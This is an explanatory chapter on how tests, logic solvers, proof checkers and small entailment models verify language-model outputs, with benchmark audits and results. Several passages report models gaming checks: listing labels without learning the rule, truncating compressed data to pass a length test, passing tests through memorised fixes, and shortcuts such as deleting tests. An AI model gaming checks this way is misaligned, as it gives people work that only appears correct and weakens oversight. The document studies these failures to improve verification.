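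In one benchmark, models have to work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tests only whether the model's answer gives each example the right label. Models trained on this benchmark learned to list the labels one by one without finding the rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

A lookup that tests whether a case exists will mostly err by rejecting real cases that the database lacks. If people use the same lookup to test whether a filing states the law correctly, it is a stand-in for that test, and it will accept every real case that the filing misdescribes. Answer-matching rules can become stand-ins too. If normalisation deletes the units, the rule compares bare numbers instead of durations, so "3 minutes" can match "3 hours".

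A team with limited time for review should therefore recheck the outputs that an answer-matching rule rejects, either by hand or with a small model that runs after the rule. When a rule tests a stand-in, most of its flags will be correct, so the team should recheck the outputs that passed.

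## Running the output through tests, logic solvers and proof checkers

If the generator writes a program, a checker can run it. A *unit test* calls a piece of the program with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Passing unit tests doesn't prove the program correct, because they cover only a few inputs and the user wants a program that works on all of them. Logic solvers and proof checkers can give stronger guarantees. A solver can establish that an answer follows from a set of written rules, and a proof checker can confirm that every step of a proof is sound. Both need a much more exact statement of what a right answer is, and many of their failures come from errors in that statement.

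### How a wrong program passes its tests

Suppose the company with the travel handbook asks a model for a function that decides whether a trip needs approval. Trips longer than five days need it, and so does any trip that the employee books less than seven days before departure. The model writes five lines:

```
def needs_approval(days, notice):
    if days > 5:
        return True
    else:
        return False
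```

Here `days` is the length of the trip and `notice` is the number of days between booking and departure. The function never uses `notice`, so it ignores the late-booking rule. The company has three tests:

| Test | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, booked 30 days ahead | False | False |
| 10 days, booked 30 days ahead | True | True |
| 8 days, booked 2 days ahead | True | True |

The function passes all three tests. The last one doesn't check the rule on late booking, because an eight-day trip needs approval anyway. Exposing the error takes a test of a short trip booked at short notice, such as a five-day trip booked four days ahead. The three tests run every line of the function, so a tool that measures how much of the code they reach would report 100%. Such a tool can't detect a line that the model should have written but didn't.

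A program can also pass a test without doing what the test was meant to check. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a compressed file had to be smaller than another one, and the tests compared only their lengths. One model's program passed by cutting the end off the compressed data, although the result was no longer a valid compressed file.

### How often tests accept wrong code

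Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks in which models repair or extend real software. One of the best known, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a reported problem and proposes a change to the code, called a patch. The tests for the patch come from the project developers' own fix, and the model does not see them.

Yao and colleagues checked 4,487 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified and four other benchmarks. A model compared each patch with the task description and wrote new tests for any requirement the patch seemed to break. A new test counted only if the benchmark's own solution passed it and a second model agreed that the description asked for the behaviour it tested. By this measure, 34.4% of the patches broke a requirement. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on the harder SWE-bench Pro,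 and 43.5% on DeepSWE, which uses handwritten tests to avoid this problem.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, got a very different result on DeepSWE. Of 1,344 passing patches from five high-scoring models, 542 behaved differently from the reference on something the instructions covered. Two models screened these 542 and agreed that 47 were wrong. A stricter review, also by a model, confirmed 12, or 0.9% of all the passing patches. Rajan treats this as a lower bound, and the patches came from different runs, but that doesn't fully explain the gap between 0.9% and 43.5%. Much of the gap probably comes from the criteria each audit used to count a difference as an error.

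The definition of a wrong patch also matters on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) counted a patch as wrong if a model could find any input on which the patch behaved differently from the reference. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 85.0% to 58.2%, which means 134 of its 425 passing patches, or 32%, failed. The paper reports this as 26.8%, which is the drop in percentage points. A patch can differ from the reference on a case that the description leaves open, so 32% probably overestimates how many patches break a requirement. The 7.6% from Yao and colleagues is a better estimate, though it comes from another model's patches.

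Adding tests lowers the number of wrong programs that pass, but the new tests can also reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of programs that passed the original tests of MBPP, an older benchmark, but failed an extended set. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong.

### How often tests reject right code

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because its tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI had picked tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there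 may be more faulty ones among the tasks that nobody audited.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so any solution that uses another name crashes before the tests begin. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a single change that fixed three problems in a mathematics library, and its description mentioned only one of the three problems tested.

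A model can still pass such tests if it remembers the developers' solution. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning included both that option and the software release that had introduced it. Passing such a test is better evidence of what the model saw in training than of how well it programs.

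OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests too thin to catch incomplete work. Engineers who reviewed the tasks named thin tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while a review led by AI agents found them in only 4.1%. Thin tests may be easy to overlook because they don't cause failures.

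### Tests written by a model

A company that asks a model for new code usually has no tests for it yet and may have a model write them, but those tests can reject correct code. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to reject known wrong fixes, then ran each test on the correct fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed the correct fix. Rajan examined six of the faulty tests and found bugs such as importing code from the wrong place or asserting the opposite of the documented behavior. The sample covers only 11 tasks and one older model, so the exact percentage won't apply to current models.

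The problem persists with newer ones, however. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, had models write tests for 619 tasks and ran them on 82,579 patches, which they had sorted into right and wrong with the official tests. The balanced accuracy in this table follows from the two other columns:

| Model writing the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Balanced accuracy |
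|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 75.3% |

The tests that caught the most wrong patches accepted only half of the right ones. GPT-5.6-sol had the most tasks on which its tests made no mistakes, but these were only 9.2% of the total. That standard is hard to meet, because a task has about 130 patches on average and the researchers had removed the easier tasks. One task was to let a web server listen on several addresses by default. The model's tests required an error message when the list of addresses was empty, which nobody had asked for, so they rejected patches that handled an empty list in another way.

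Two quick runs would expose many bad tests. A new test should fail on the program as it was before the fix, because a test that already passes there can't show that the fix works. It should also pass on a solution known to be correct. All 65 of Rajan's faulty tests failed this second check. Asking a model to assess the tests is a poor substitute for running them. In one of Rajan's runs, a model judged that new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. The second check needs a correct solution, which benchmarks include but a company asking for new code won't have. Without one, someone should read a failed test before concluding that the program is wrong.

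### Applying written rules with a logic solver

A logic solver doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right inputs. It works on formulas, and the approval rule is easy to write as one:

approval ⇔ (days > 5) or (notice < 7)

The symbol ⇔ means that the two sides are either both true or both false. Suppose the assistant answers that a trip doesn't need approval. Given the rule and the facts of the trip, the solver searches for a situation in which this answer is true and for one in which it is false. The verdict depends on which of these situations exist.

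| Facts | Can the answer be true? | Can it be false? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days, 10 days' notice | Yes | No | Valid |
| 5 days, 4 days' notice | No | Yes | Invalid |
| 5 days, notice unknown | Yes | Yes | Undetermined |

If the answer can be neither true nor false, the rules and facts contradict each other and someone has to correct them.

The second row is the travel reply that passed all six checks earlier. The solver applies every rule it has, so nobody needs to notice that the clause on late bookings is relevant. The third row shows that the assistant should have asked when the employee booked.

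Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, built a checker of this kind and tried it on Singapore's law on rapid transit, which bans chewing gum on railway premises. An expert writes the ban as InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x), meaning that if x is on railway premises, x isn't chewing gum. The expert also describes both terms in plain English. A component called the perception agent then reads the text to be checked and marks each term true, false or unknown for each person.

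In the paper's example, Alex is chewing gum on a crowded train when a jolt sends the gum onto a stranger's shirt. Both terms are true of Alex, which contradicts the rule, so the checker reports a violation. The text has no information on whether the stranger is chewing gum, so the checker records this as unknown instead of assuming it's false.

The checker can also use its rules to derive new statements and prompt the generator about them. For example, if the generator outputs that 15.2 is greater than 15.12, the checker can apply the rule that multiplying both numbers by the same positive number keeps their order. It then derives that 15.2 × 10 is greater than 15.12 × 10 and prompts the generator to compare those products. A contradictory reply reveals an error, but the check misses a mistake that the generator makes both times.

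On the transit law, adding RvLLM to a model increased its detection rate for violations by 15.7% to 50.2%, depending on the model. RvLLM found nearly all the errors in 100 number comparisons, but only 52.2% of the wrong solutions to inequality problems. The experts had written rules for only part of the algebra in those problems, and a solver can't detect violations of rules it hasn't been given.

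### Errors in the translation

The logic in such a checker is reliable, but it operates on a translation of the text, usually one made by a language model. Suppose an employee writes, "I booked yesterday and fly on Thursday." If the model calculates the notice as ten days instead of four, the solver will reason correctly from the wrong number and conclude that the trip needs no approval. The "valid" verdict then looks more trustworthy than the translation it depends on.

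Turning the handbook into formulas is also a translation, but the company does it once and an expert can read the result. The facts have to be extracted again for every reply, normally without anyone checking them, so it makes sense to display them with the verdict. The employee can correct "five days, ten days' notice" at a glance, without understanding the formulas.

Few published figures separate translation errors from other errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that has a model translate answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six answers it accepted was wrong.

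Another option is to apply formal rules to a form instead of to free text. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system for writing damage reports on medical devices. The system applies formal rules only to the form that staff fill in before the model writes anything. For example, a form that contains a safety-critical term must also give a type of failure and a risk category. The system checks the finished report by comparing dates and serial numbers directly with the source and using a similarity score for ordinary sentences. These checks caught over 83% of invented dates and serial numbers and 72% of invented statements, but they lack the guarantees of a solver.

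### How a small kernel checks a proof

A solver has to search for an answer, which requires a large, complicated program and sometimes takes too long. A proof checker's task is simpler because it only has to confirm each step of a finished proof. In Lean, the proof assistant used in much of the research on AI and mathematics, a component called the kernel does this checking.

A proof checker can verify, for example, that the sum of two even numbers is even. If a and b are even, then a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n. So a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is even. The checker's kernel confirms that the first step only replaces a with 2m and b with 2n, and that the second applies the distributive law, whose proof it has already checked. If the final expression had been 2(m − n), no law would justify the second step and the kernel would reject it.

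Checking a proof this way doesn't require knowing how to find one. The kernel would check the result in the same way even if the model had tried a thousand approaches or used mathematics that few people know. Like the odd loop in the colouring example, the proof is a witness that a simple program can use to certify the work of a much more capable model.

The software around the kernel can still have bugs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one in versions of Lean before 4.20 that let a command report success although the kernel had not checked the proof in the ordinary way. At least three proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 contained this fault. A proof can also rest on an extra axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and that axiom may be the statement to be proved. The remedy is to use a corrected version of Lean, print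 the axioms behind each proof, and reject any that aren't on a short approved list.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Even with those precautions, someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. The tools proved a fault in 398 cases, for example by finding numbers for which the supposed theorem is false. Neither figure is an error rate, because several versions are copies of the same benchmark and some warnings are false alarms. ProverBench alone accounts for 208 of the 398, mostly because its files contain axioms.

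Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. The insurer might want to prove that its payout, the claim minus the customer's share, never falls below zero. If the formal statement uses natural numbers, it is true whatever the program does about small claims. The kernel will accept the proof, but the real program may still calculate a payout of −£50.

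In other cases the translation drops part of the problem. One exercise asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but its Lean version includes only the inequality. An early version of another problem had contradictory assumptions, which can be used to prove anything. The Lean statement of Problem 124, from the list of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, was weaker than he had intended. Nobody noticed until an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof, so it is worth rereading the statement when a proof is surprisingly easy.

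Faulty problem statements can raise a model's score if they are too weak, or lower it if they are impossible. For example, two models solved none of 20 problems with proven faults, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two.

Language models can help find such errors, but they raise many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare 92 statements with the original problems, it caught 91% of the labelled faults, but only 24% of its flags were right. The flags are still useful for deciding which statements an expert should read first.

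### Stating what a program should do

For programs, the formal statement is a *specification*, which describes what the result must be for every allowed input. Ma and colleagues give an example from a plotting library that cut off part of a graph. Their specification requires every point to lie inside the frame and each side of the frame to touch a point. Without the second condition, a useless program that drew an enormous frame would also satisfy the specification.

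The researchers used a model to prepare specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the tasks without a specification. When it had to write its own specification and prove its code against it, it solved between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the proof software. When the researchers supplied the specification, the average rose to 95.1%. However, the model that prepared those specifications had access to the developers' fixes and the hidden tests, which nobody has for a new problem.

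Only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote by itself passed an audit. They were usually right about the functions they described, but 42.5% of them left out other functions that the fix also had to change. A program could therefore be proved correct where the specification applied and still be wrong elsewhere. These omissions are like the missing clause in the travel reply.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing can prove that a specification matches an informal request. Their proof also covers only the version of the code in the proof software's language, while users run the Python version. They compared the two by running them on at least 100,000 generated inputs and by having models look for differences, so part of the guarantee depends on testing.

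Ordinary tests can also expose a weak specification. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in solver that tries to prove that code meets its specification. One of their examples is a function that returns the position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is absent. A careless specification might require only that any list position the function returns contains the number, so a function that always returned −1 would meet it.

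To catch this, the researchers included a test in which the function searches the list 1, 4, 4, 6 for 1 and should return 0 (positions count from zero). Dafny tries to prove the expected result from the specification alone, without running the test or using the code, and it can't do so with the careless specification. Two models working in parallel produced specifications and supporting annotations that passed Dafny's checks, including these tests, for 98.2% of 110 programs. The programs were short, about 23 lines on average, and some took several rounds of repair. The researchers also had to forbid shortcuts, such as deleting the tests or adding assumptions that Dafny would accept without proof.

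## Choosing or training a small model to check claims against a source

Most text that a large model writes has no test suite or formal specification, but it often has a source, such as the insurer's policy document. A small model can compare ordinary sentences with that source, as the textual entailment classifiers mentioned earlier do.

### From a document and a claim to a score

The model takes a document and one claim and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which developers usually treat as the probability that the document supports the claim. They flag claims that score below a threshold, often 0.5. Entailment classifiers traditionally had three labels (supported, contradicted and neither), but *MiniCheck* and most later checkers merge the last two into "unsupported". A flag therefore doesn't show whether the document contradicts the claim or just doesn't cover it.

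Many documents are longer than a small model can handle well. The usual remedy is to split the document into chunks, score the claim against each chunk, and keep the highest score. The table gives invented scores for three sentences from an insurer's draft, each checked against a policy split into three chunks. The third sentence is wrong because the policy allows only 28 days.

| Sentence | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Highest |
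|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your policy covers burst pipes. | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| You pay the first £250. | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| You have 30 days to claim. | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The insurer can flag only the last sentence. If it wants one score for the whole reply, it has to combine the three. The average is 0.67, which passes the reply, while the minimum is 0.14, which flags it. The minimum is better at catching a single wrong sentence, but it also flags a correct reply if the checker wrongly gives one sentence a low score, which is more likely in long replies.

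*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) compared cutting documents short with splitting them into chunks, using summaries of documents with a median length of about 3,500 characters. Its main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen faulty summary gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 50%. The model scored 57% when it received only the first 800 characters of each document and 63% with the first 1,600. With 3,200 it fell back to 58%, because many inputs were now longer than the model was designed for. It gave no error message, so a developer might not notice the problem. Splitting the documents into chunks gave 63% when the chunks' minimum score was used and 68% when their average was used, but took about twenty times as many runs of the model.

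Keeping the highest score can also cause errors, because a chunk that supports the claim outweighs any chunk that contradicts it. In the travel example, a chunk with clause 4.2 supports "approval not needed", and the score stays high even if the next chunk contains the exception for late bookings. A claim that depends on two sentences in different chunks may get a low score from both. The chance of accepting a false claim also grows with the number of chunks. If the model wrongly found support for a false claim in 3% of chunks, and these errors were independent, it would accept the claim for a ten-chunk document with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. Searching more documents for support also raises this probability, so it is better to give the checker a few relevant passages than everything a search returns.

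### Verdicts, reasons and marked words

The simplest checkers output only a score. This makes them fast, but a reviewer can't see which part of a claim failed. *MiniCheck* suggests splitting a flagged claim into separate facts and checking each one.

In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which choose among fixed answers and give a probability for each instead of writing text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them against gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model. The decision models took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds per answer, compared with about two seconds for gpt-6-sol, and cost 0.5% to 10% as much.

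Other checkers write a short explanation before they give a verdict. This takes longer but gives the reviewer something to inspect. However, a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee a correct verdict or show how the model reached it.

A checker can also score each word of the output, so that an interface can underline "30 days" instead of flagging the whole sentence. Training and testing such a checker requires texts in which people have marked the faulty words, which takes a lot of work. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the faulty words in hundreds of summaries and explain each mark, but tested detectors only on their verdicts for whole summaries. The evidence on whether small models can locate a fault is much weaker than the evidence on whether they can tell that a text contains one.

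### How MiniCheck learned to combine sentences

Little suitable data existed in 2024 for training a small checker, because entailment datasets rarely contained claims that combined several facts from different parts of a document. *MiniCheck* therefore used GPT-4 to write training examples that a model couldn't solve by finding one matching sentence.

Their first method starts with a claim written by a person. One model splits the claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only when combined. For the claim "Anna's trip needed approval", the sentences might be "Anna booked on Monday and left on Thursday" and "Trips booked less than a week ahead need approval". GPT-4 then writes a document that includes both sentences but doesn't state the conclusion. This document supports the claim. To make an unsupported example, GPT-4 writes another document that leaves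 out one of the sentences. Because the two documents are very similar, checking which words they share with the claim is little help in telling them apart.

The second method starts with real documents, which makes the examples more natural. GPT-4 summarises part of a document in one sentence. The developers then delete the original sentences one at a time, and after each deletion GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports.

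The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The developers added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing entailment collection, and trained a 770-million-parameter model on the combined set. Its balanced accuracy was 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Checking about 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4, over 400 times as much.

The new examples mattered more than the size of the model. Without them, the same model scored 59.9%. An older entailment model with 11 billion parameters and 1.7 million training examples scored only 61.0%. How carefully the examples were built also mattered. The developers tried having GPT-4 simply insert errors into summaries, but a model trained on those summaries did worse than guessing on examples from the first method.

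Three of the researchers checked 80 examples and found that about 80% had the right label. Many of the disputed cases were ambiguous. For instance, one claim was that a woman married in the town of Spean Bridge, but the document mentioned only that the couple lived there after the wedding. The labels were still good enough to train a useful checker.

### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

These scores come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that *MiniCheck* assembled from existing datasets. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, it tests whether models can tell if documents support a statement. Each example has a document, a claim and a human label. Most claims come from model-written summaries or answers, and their errors arose naturally instead of being planted. The benchmark began with ten datasets and now has eleven, with 29,320 test claims.

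The leaderboard calculates balanced accuracy for each dataset and takes the plain average, so a small dataset counts as much as a large one. RAGTruth has 16,371 claims, while AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, has 558, of which only 57 are unsupported. Catching one more of those 57 raises a checker's score on that dataset by 0.9 points and its overall average by 0.08, which is more than the gap between the two best averages in November 2026.

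Some of the labels in LLM-AggreFact are wrong. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) found that at least 6% of the labels in AggreFact, which supplies two of LLM-AggreFact's eleven datasets, were mistaken. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined a sample from LLM-AggreFact and three other collections. They first discarded about 42% of the examples because a model considered the statement impossible to judge or ambiguous by itself, as in "This is not considered overpopulation". They then used several large models to find suspicious labels among the remaining 1,749 examples, and people reviewed 344 of them. The label was wrong in 117 cases (6.7% of the 1,749) and debatable in another 159 (9.1%). One debatable label depended on knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.

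Seo and colleagues warn against applying these percentages to the full datasets, but the errors were common enough to change the ranking. A seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck ranked second of nine models on the original labels but fifth on the corrected ones, behind several larger models it had previously outscored. So a lead of a point or two on this benchmark is weak evidence that one checker is better than another.

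### The checkers of 2026

In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write a short explanation before its verdict. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model that also justifies its verdicts. GauntletScore, the commercial system from Hobbs and Hinson, combines the answers of three models. The table compares their published scores on LLM-AggreFact with those of some single models.

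| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Three commercial models | 79.5% |
| nimble-v4-max (decision model) | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| Clef (decision model) | 27 billion | 79.0% |
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 78.1% |
| nimble-v4 (decision model) | 9 billion | 77.8% |
| MiniCheck, larger version | 7 billion | 77.4% |
| HalluGuard | 4 billion | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 75.9% |

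ThinknCheck's score is impressive for its size, but it had an advantage because Rao and colleagues trained it on LLM-AggreFact's development examples, which come from the same datasets as the test examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation and a verdict for each of 30,400 examples, and the researchers kept the 24,100 on which its verdict matched the human label.

Without the reasoning step, the same model scored only 57.5%. However, the original MiniCheck scored 74.7% with fewer parameters and no written reasoning, although on the earlier set of ten datasets. Seo and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter checker, ClearCheck, that was about equally accurate with or without written reasoning. Written reasoning clearly helped ThinknCheck, but the size of the gain probably depends on that model and its training. Asking the untrained base model to reason first lowered its score from 55.7%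 to 51.4%.

The evidence on unfamiliar material is also hard to interpret. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, Rao and colleagues report 64.7% for ThinknCheck and 50.0% for the larger MiniCheck, which is no better than guessing. But Seo and colleagues tested the same version of MiniCheck on a small, cleaned sample of SciFact and got 89.8% on a related measure, macro F1. Cleaner labels can hardly explain such a large gap, so one of the two tests may have been set up incorrectly. ThinknCheck's version without reasoning scored 21.7% on SciFact. Reversing all its verdicts would have given 78.3%, so this too looks more like a problem with the test than with the model's ability to check claims.

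ThinknCheck is weak at arithmetic. It judged 52.2% of claims made from school mathematics problems correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Adding about 1,000 scientific and arithmetic examples to its training raised this to 61.0%, which is still poor. For such claims, a program that recomputes the figure is a much better check.

HalluGuard was trained on synthetic claims based on web pages, together with reasoning from a larger model. On RAGTruth it scored 84.4%, about the same as the larger MiniCheck's 84.0%. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that their eight-billion-parameter checker beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and o3 across twelve tasks. They trained it with rewards for both correct verdicts and good explanations.

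GauntletScore is less relevant to anyone who wants a small checker, because a large general-purpose model has to judge about four in five claims, in addition to the two low-cost decision models that judge every claim. The system scores only 0.06 points higher than nimble-v4-max, and the 95% interval for its own score is about two points wide. Compared with the better of its two decision models, the full system catches more unsupported claims (77% versus 67%) but passes fewer supported ones (82% versus 89%).

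Liu and colleagues found an even clearer case of similar scores with different errors. On 2,675 answers and summaries from RAGTruth, three models had almost the same balanced accuracy:

| Model | Catch rate | False rejects among sound outputs | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx (decision model) | 68.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | $0.09 |
| jev (decision model) | 79.4% | 14.4% | 82.5% | $0.22 |
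| gpt-6-sol | 94.1% | 28.8% | 82.7% | $10.97 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are faulty. The first model would flag about 97 outputs and miss 32 faulty ones. The last would flag about 353 and miss 6. A company with two reviewers and low-risk text might prefer the first, while a hospital might choose the last despite the extra work and cost.

### Hard summaries

FaithBench is a harder test of these checkers. Bao and colleagues took summaries by ten models and looked for articles on which five popular detectors often disagreed. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination, labelled 660 of these summaries. They distinguished unwanted errors from questionable cases and from benign additions, which were true but absent from the source. Twelve detectors had a balanced accuracy of between 45% and 58%, where guessing would score 50%. The original MiniCheck scored 50.5%.

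Part of this drop comes from how the researchers chose the summaries. If detectors disagree about a summary, some of them must be wrong, so those detectors will do badly on a test made of such summaries. But MiniCheck wasn't one of the five detectors and still did badly. Agreement among annotators was also sometimes no better than chance in the first round, and it rose substantially only after discussion.

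Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, removed the benign and questionable cases and compared detectors on FaithBench and three more familiar datasets. These are some of their results for detectors that judged each summary as a whole:

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
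| HHEM-2.1-Open, 110 million parameters | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| o3-mini, a general reasoning model | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |

The fine-tuned detectors' scores fell to near chance even without the borderline cases. HHEM was at a disadvantage because it had been used to help select the articles, but MiniCheck had not. The general model's score fell less. Splitting the summaries into claims before checking them raised HHEM's score on FaithBench to 66.7%, but MiniCheck's only to 60.1%. A score near 80% on the usual datasets may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector catches subtle errors by a newer generator. These results predate the decision models of 2026, so they don't show how well those models would do.

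Tamber and colleagues tried to improve detection with FaithJudge, a method that gives a large model other summaries of the same article, along with human annotations that show which words are wrong and why. To test it, they gave the model nine annotated summaries of each FaithBench article and asked it to judge the tenth. With these examples, o3-mini scored 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best detector without them. It caught 322 of 396 faulty summaries and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones.

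The examples can help even a small model. Qwen-2.5, with seven billion parameters, scored 71.9%, higher than any detector that didn't use annotations. But a Llama model with eight billion parameters scored only 60.8%, so the method doesn't work equally well for every small model.

FaithJudge needs people to annotate several outputs for each source, so it can't check a summary of a new article. It suits a leaderboard that gives every new generator the same articles. It might also suit a company whose assistant answers questions about the same handbook every day, since staff could annotate past replies and supply the relevant ones to the checker. The 84% result might not carry over to that setting and would need to be tested there.

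### Checking on an ordinary laptop

Some organisations can't send documents to an outside provider and have no graphics processors, the chips that normally run these models. Faujdar and Kadvani compared detectors that run on a laptop's ordinary processor. One detector measured how many words the output shared with the source in the same order, and two compared the texts' meaning using numerical representations. Another was an entailment model with 184 million parameters, which Faujdar and Kadvani also combined with one of the similarity measures.

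The combination ranked a faulty answer as more suspicious than a sound one 87% of the time on short answers to questions. The rate was 75% on dialogue but only 57% on summaries, before the researchers cut the documents into chunks. The entailment model processed about four outputs a second, which is fast enough for many uses.

The 87% is probably too optimistic, because the combination treats *greater* similarity to the source as a sign of error. This works on the HaluEval benchmark because ChatGPT wrote its false answers to sound plausible, and they tend to repeat more of the source than the true ones. In real outputs, greater similarity may instead be a sign of accuracy. The entailment model doesn't rely on this pattern, and scored 80% on answers and 71% on dialogue by itself. Those figures are a safer guide, although they also come from errors written for the benchmark. The model wrongly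 flagged some very short answers, such as "two", and missed fluent fabrications, such as a false account of where a company was founded.

### Choosing a checker

A sensible first step is to test an existing small checker and a large model on a few hundred of the generator's own outputs. The large model's prompt should include some worked examples. Seo and colleagues found that nine examples improved all but one of the models they tested, and OpenAI's o1 with these examples did best overall. A large model can also judge all the sentences of a summary in one call. In *MiniCheck*'s test on dialogue summaries, this reduced GPT-4's cost from $16.70 to $6.72 with almost no change in accuracy. If the small checker does nearly as well, there is little reason to pay for the large one.

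A larger model is most useful when a claim requires several steps of inference. On CoverBench, a collection of complex claims that often involve tables, Seo and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 59.3% for the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck and 75.1% for o1. Training can reduce this gap. ClearCheck's developers created 25,200 training examples by linking facts from several Wikipedia articles, which raised their small checker's score on CoverBench from 58.5% to 66.0%. A company could create similar training examples from its own documents, but it should have people label the test examples, since a checker trained on a model's verdicts may repeat that model's mistakes.

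Long documents are harder for all of these checkers. On LLM-AggreFact, the better of GauntletScore's two decision models scored 80.2% when the source had fewer than 200 words and 74.7% when it had 800 or more. Anyone checking long contracts or reports should test the checker on documents of that length and make sure chunks keep a clause together with its exceptions.

*MiniCheck*'s developers trained and tested it only in English. Results in one language may not carry over to another, and the checkers available in other languages can be weaker. In *Halluscoring 2026*, a competition on detecting errors in Arabic answers, the best systems scored about 77% on the same ranking measure that Faujdar and Kadvani used. A team working in Arabic or Welsh needs test examples in that language, even if the checker's developer describes it as multilingual.

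A checker's average score can also hide large differences between kinds of text. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, the better of GauntletScore's two decision models caught 81% of the unsupported claims in REVEAL, which contains models' reasoning about factual questions, but only 47% of those in a set of interview summaries. For a team that summarises reports, the results on summaries are therefore more useful than the overall average.

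If the checker's score will decide which outputs people review, it should be *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the claims it gives a 90% probability of support are in fact supported. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested the decision model Jev on LLM-AggreFact and another collection, and found an average gap of 7 to 12 percentage points between its probabilities and the actual frequencies. Other models are further off. Liu and colleagues found that gpt-6-luna was at least 90% confident in 65% of its verdicts, but only 77% of those were right. The team can use its own labelled examples to choose a better threshold than 0.5. In *MiniCheck*'s comparison, tuning the threshold raised one older checker's balanced accuracy from 62% to 71%, but MiniCheck itself gained less than half a point.

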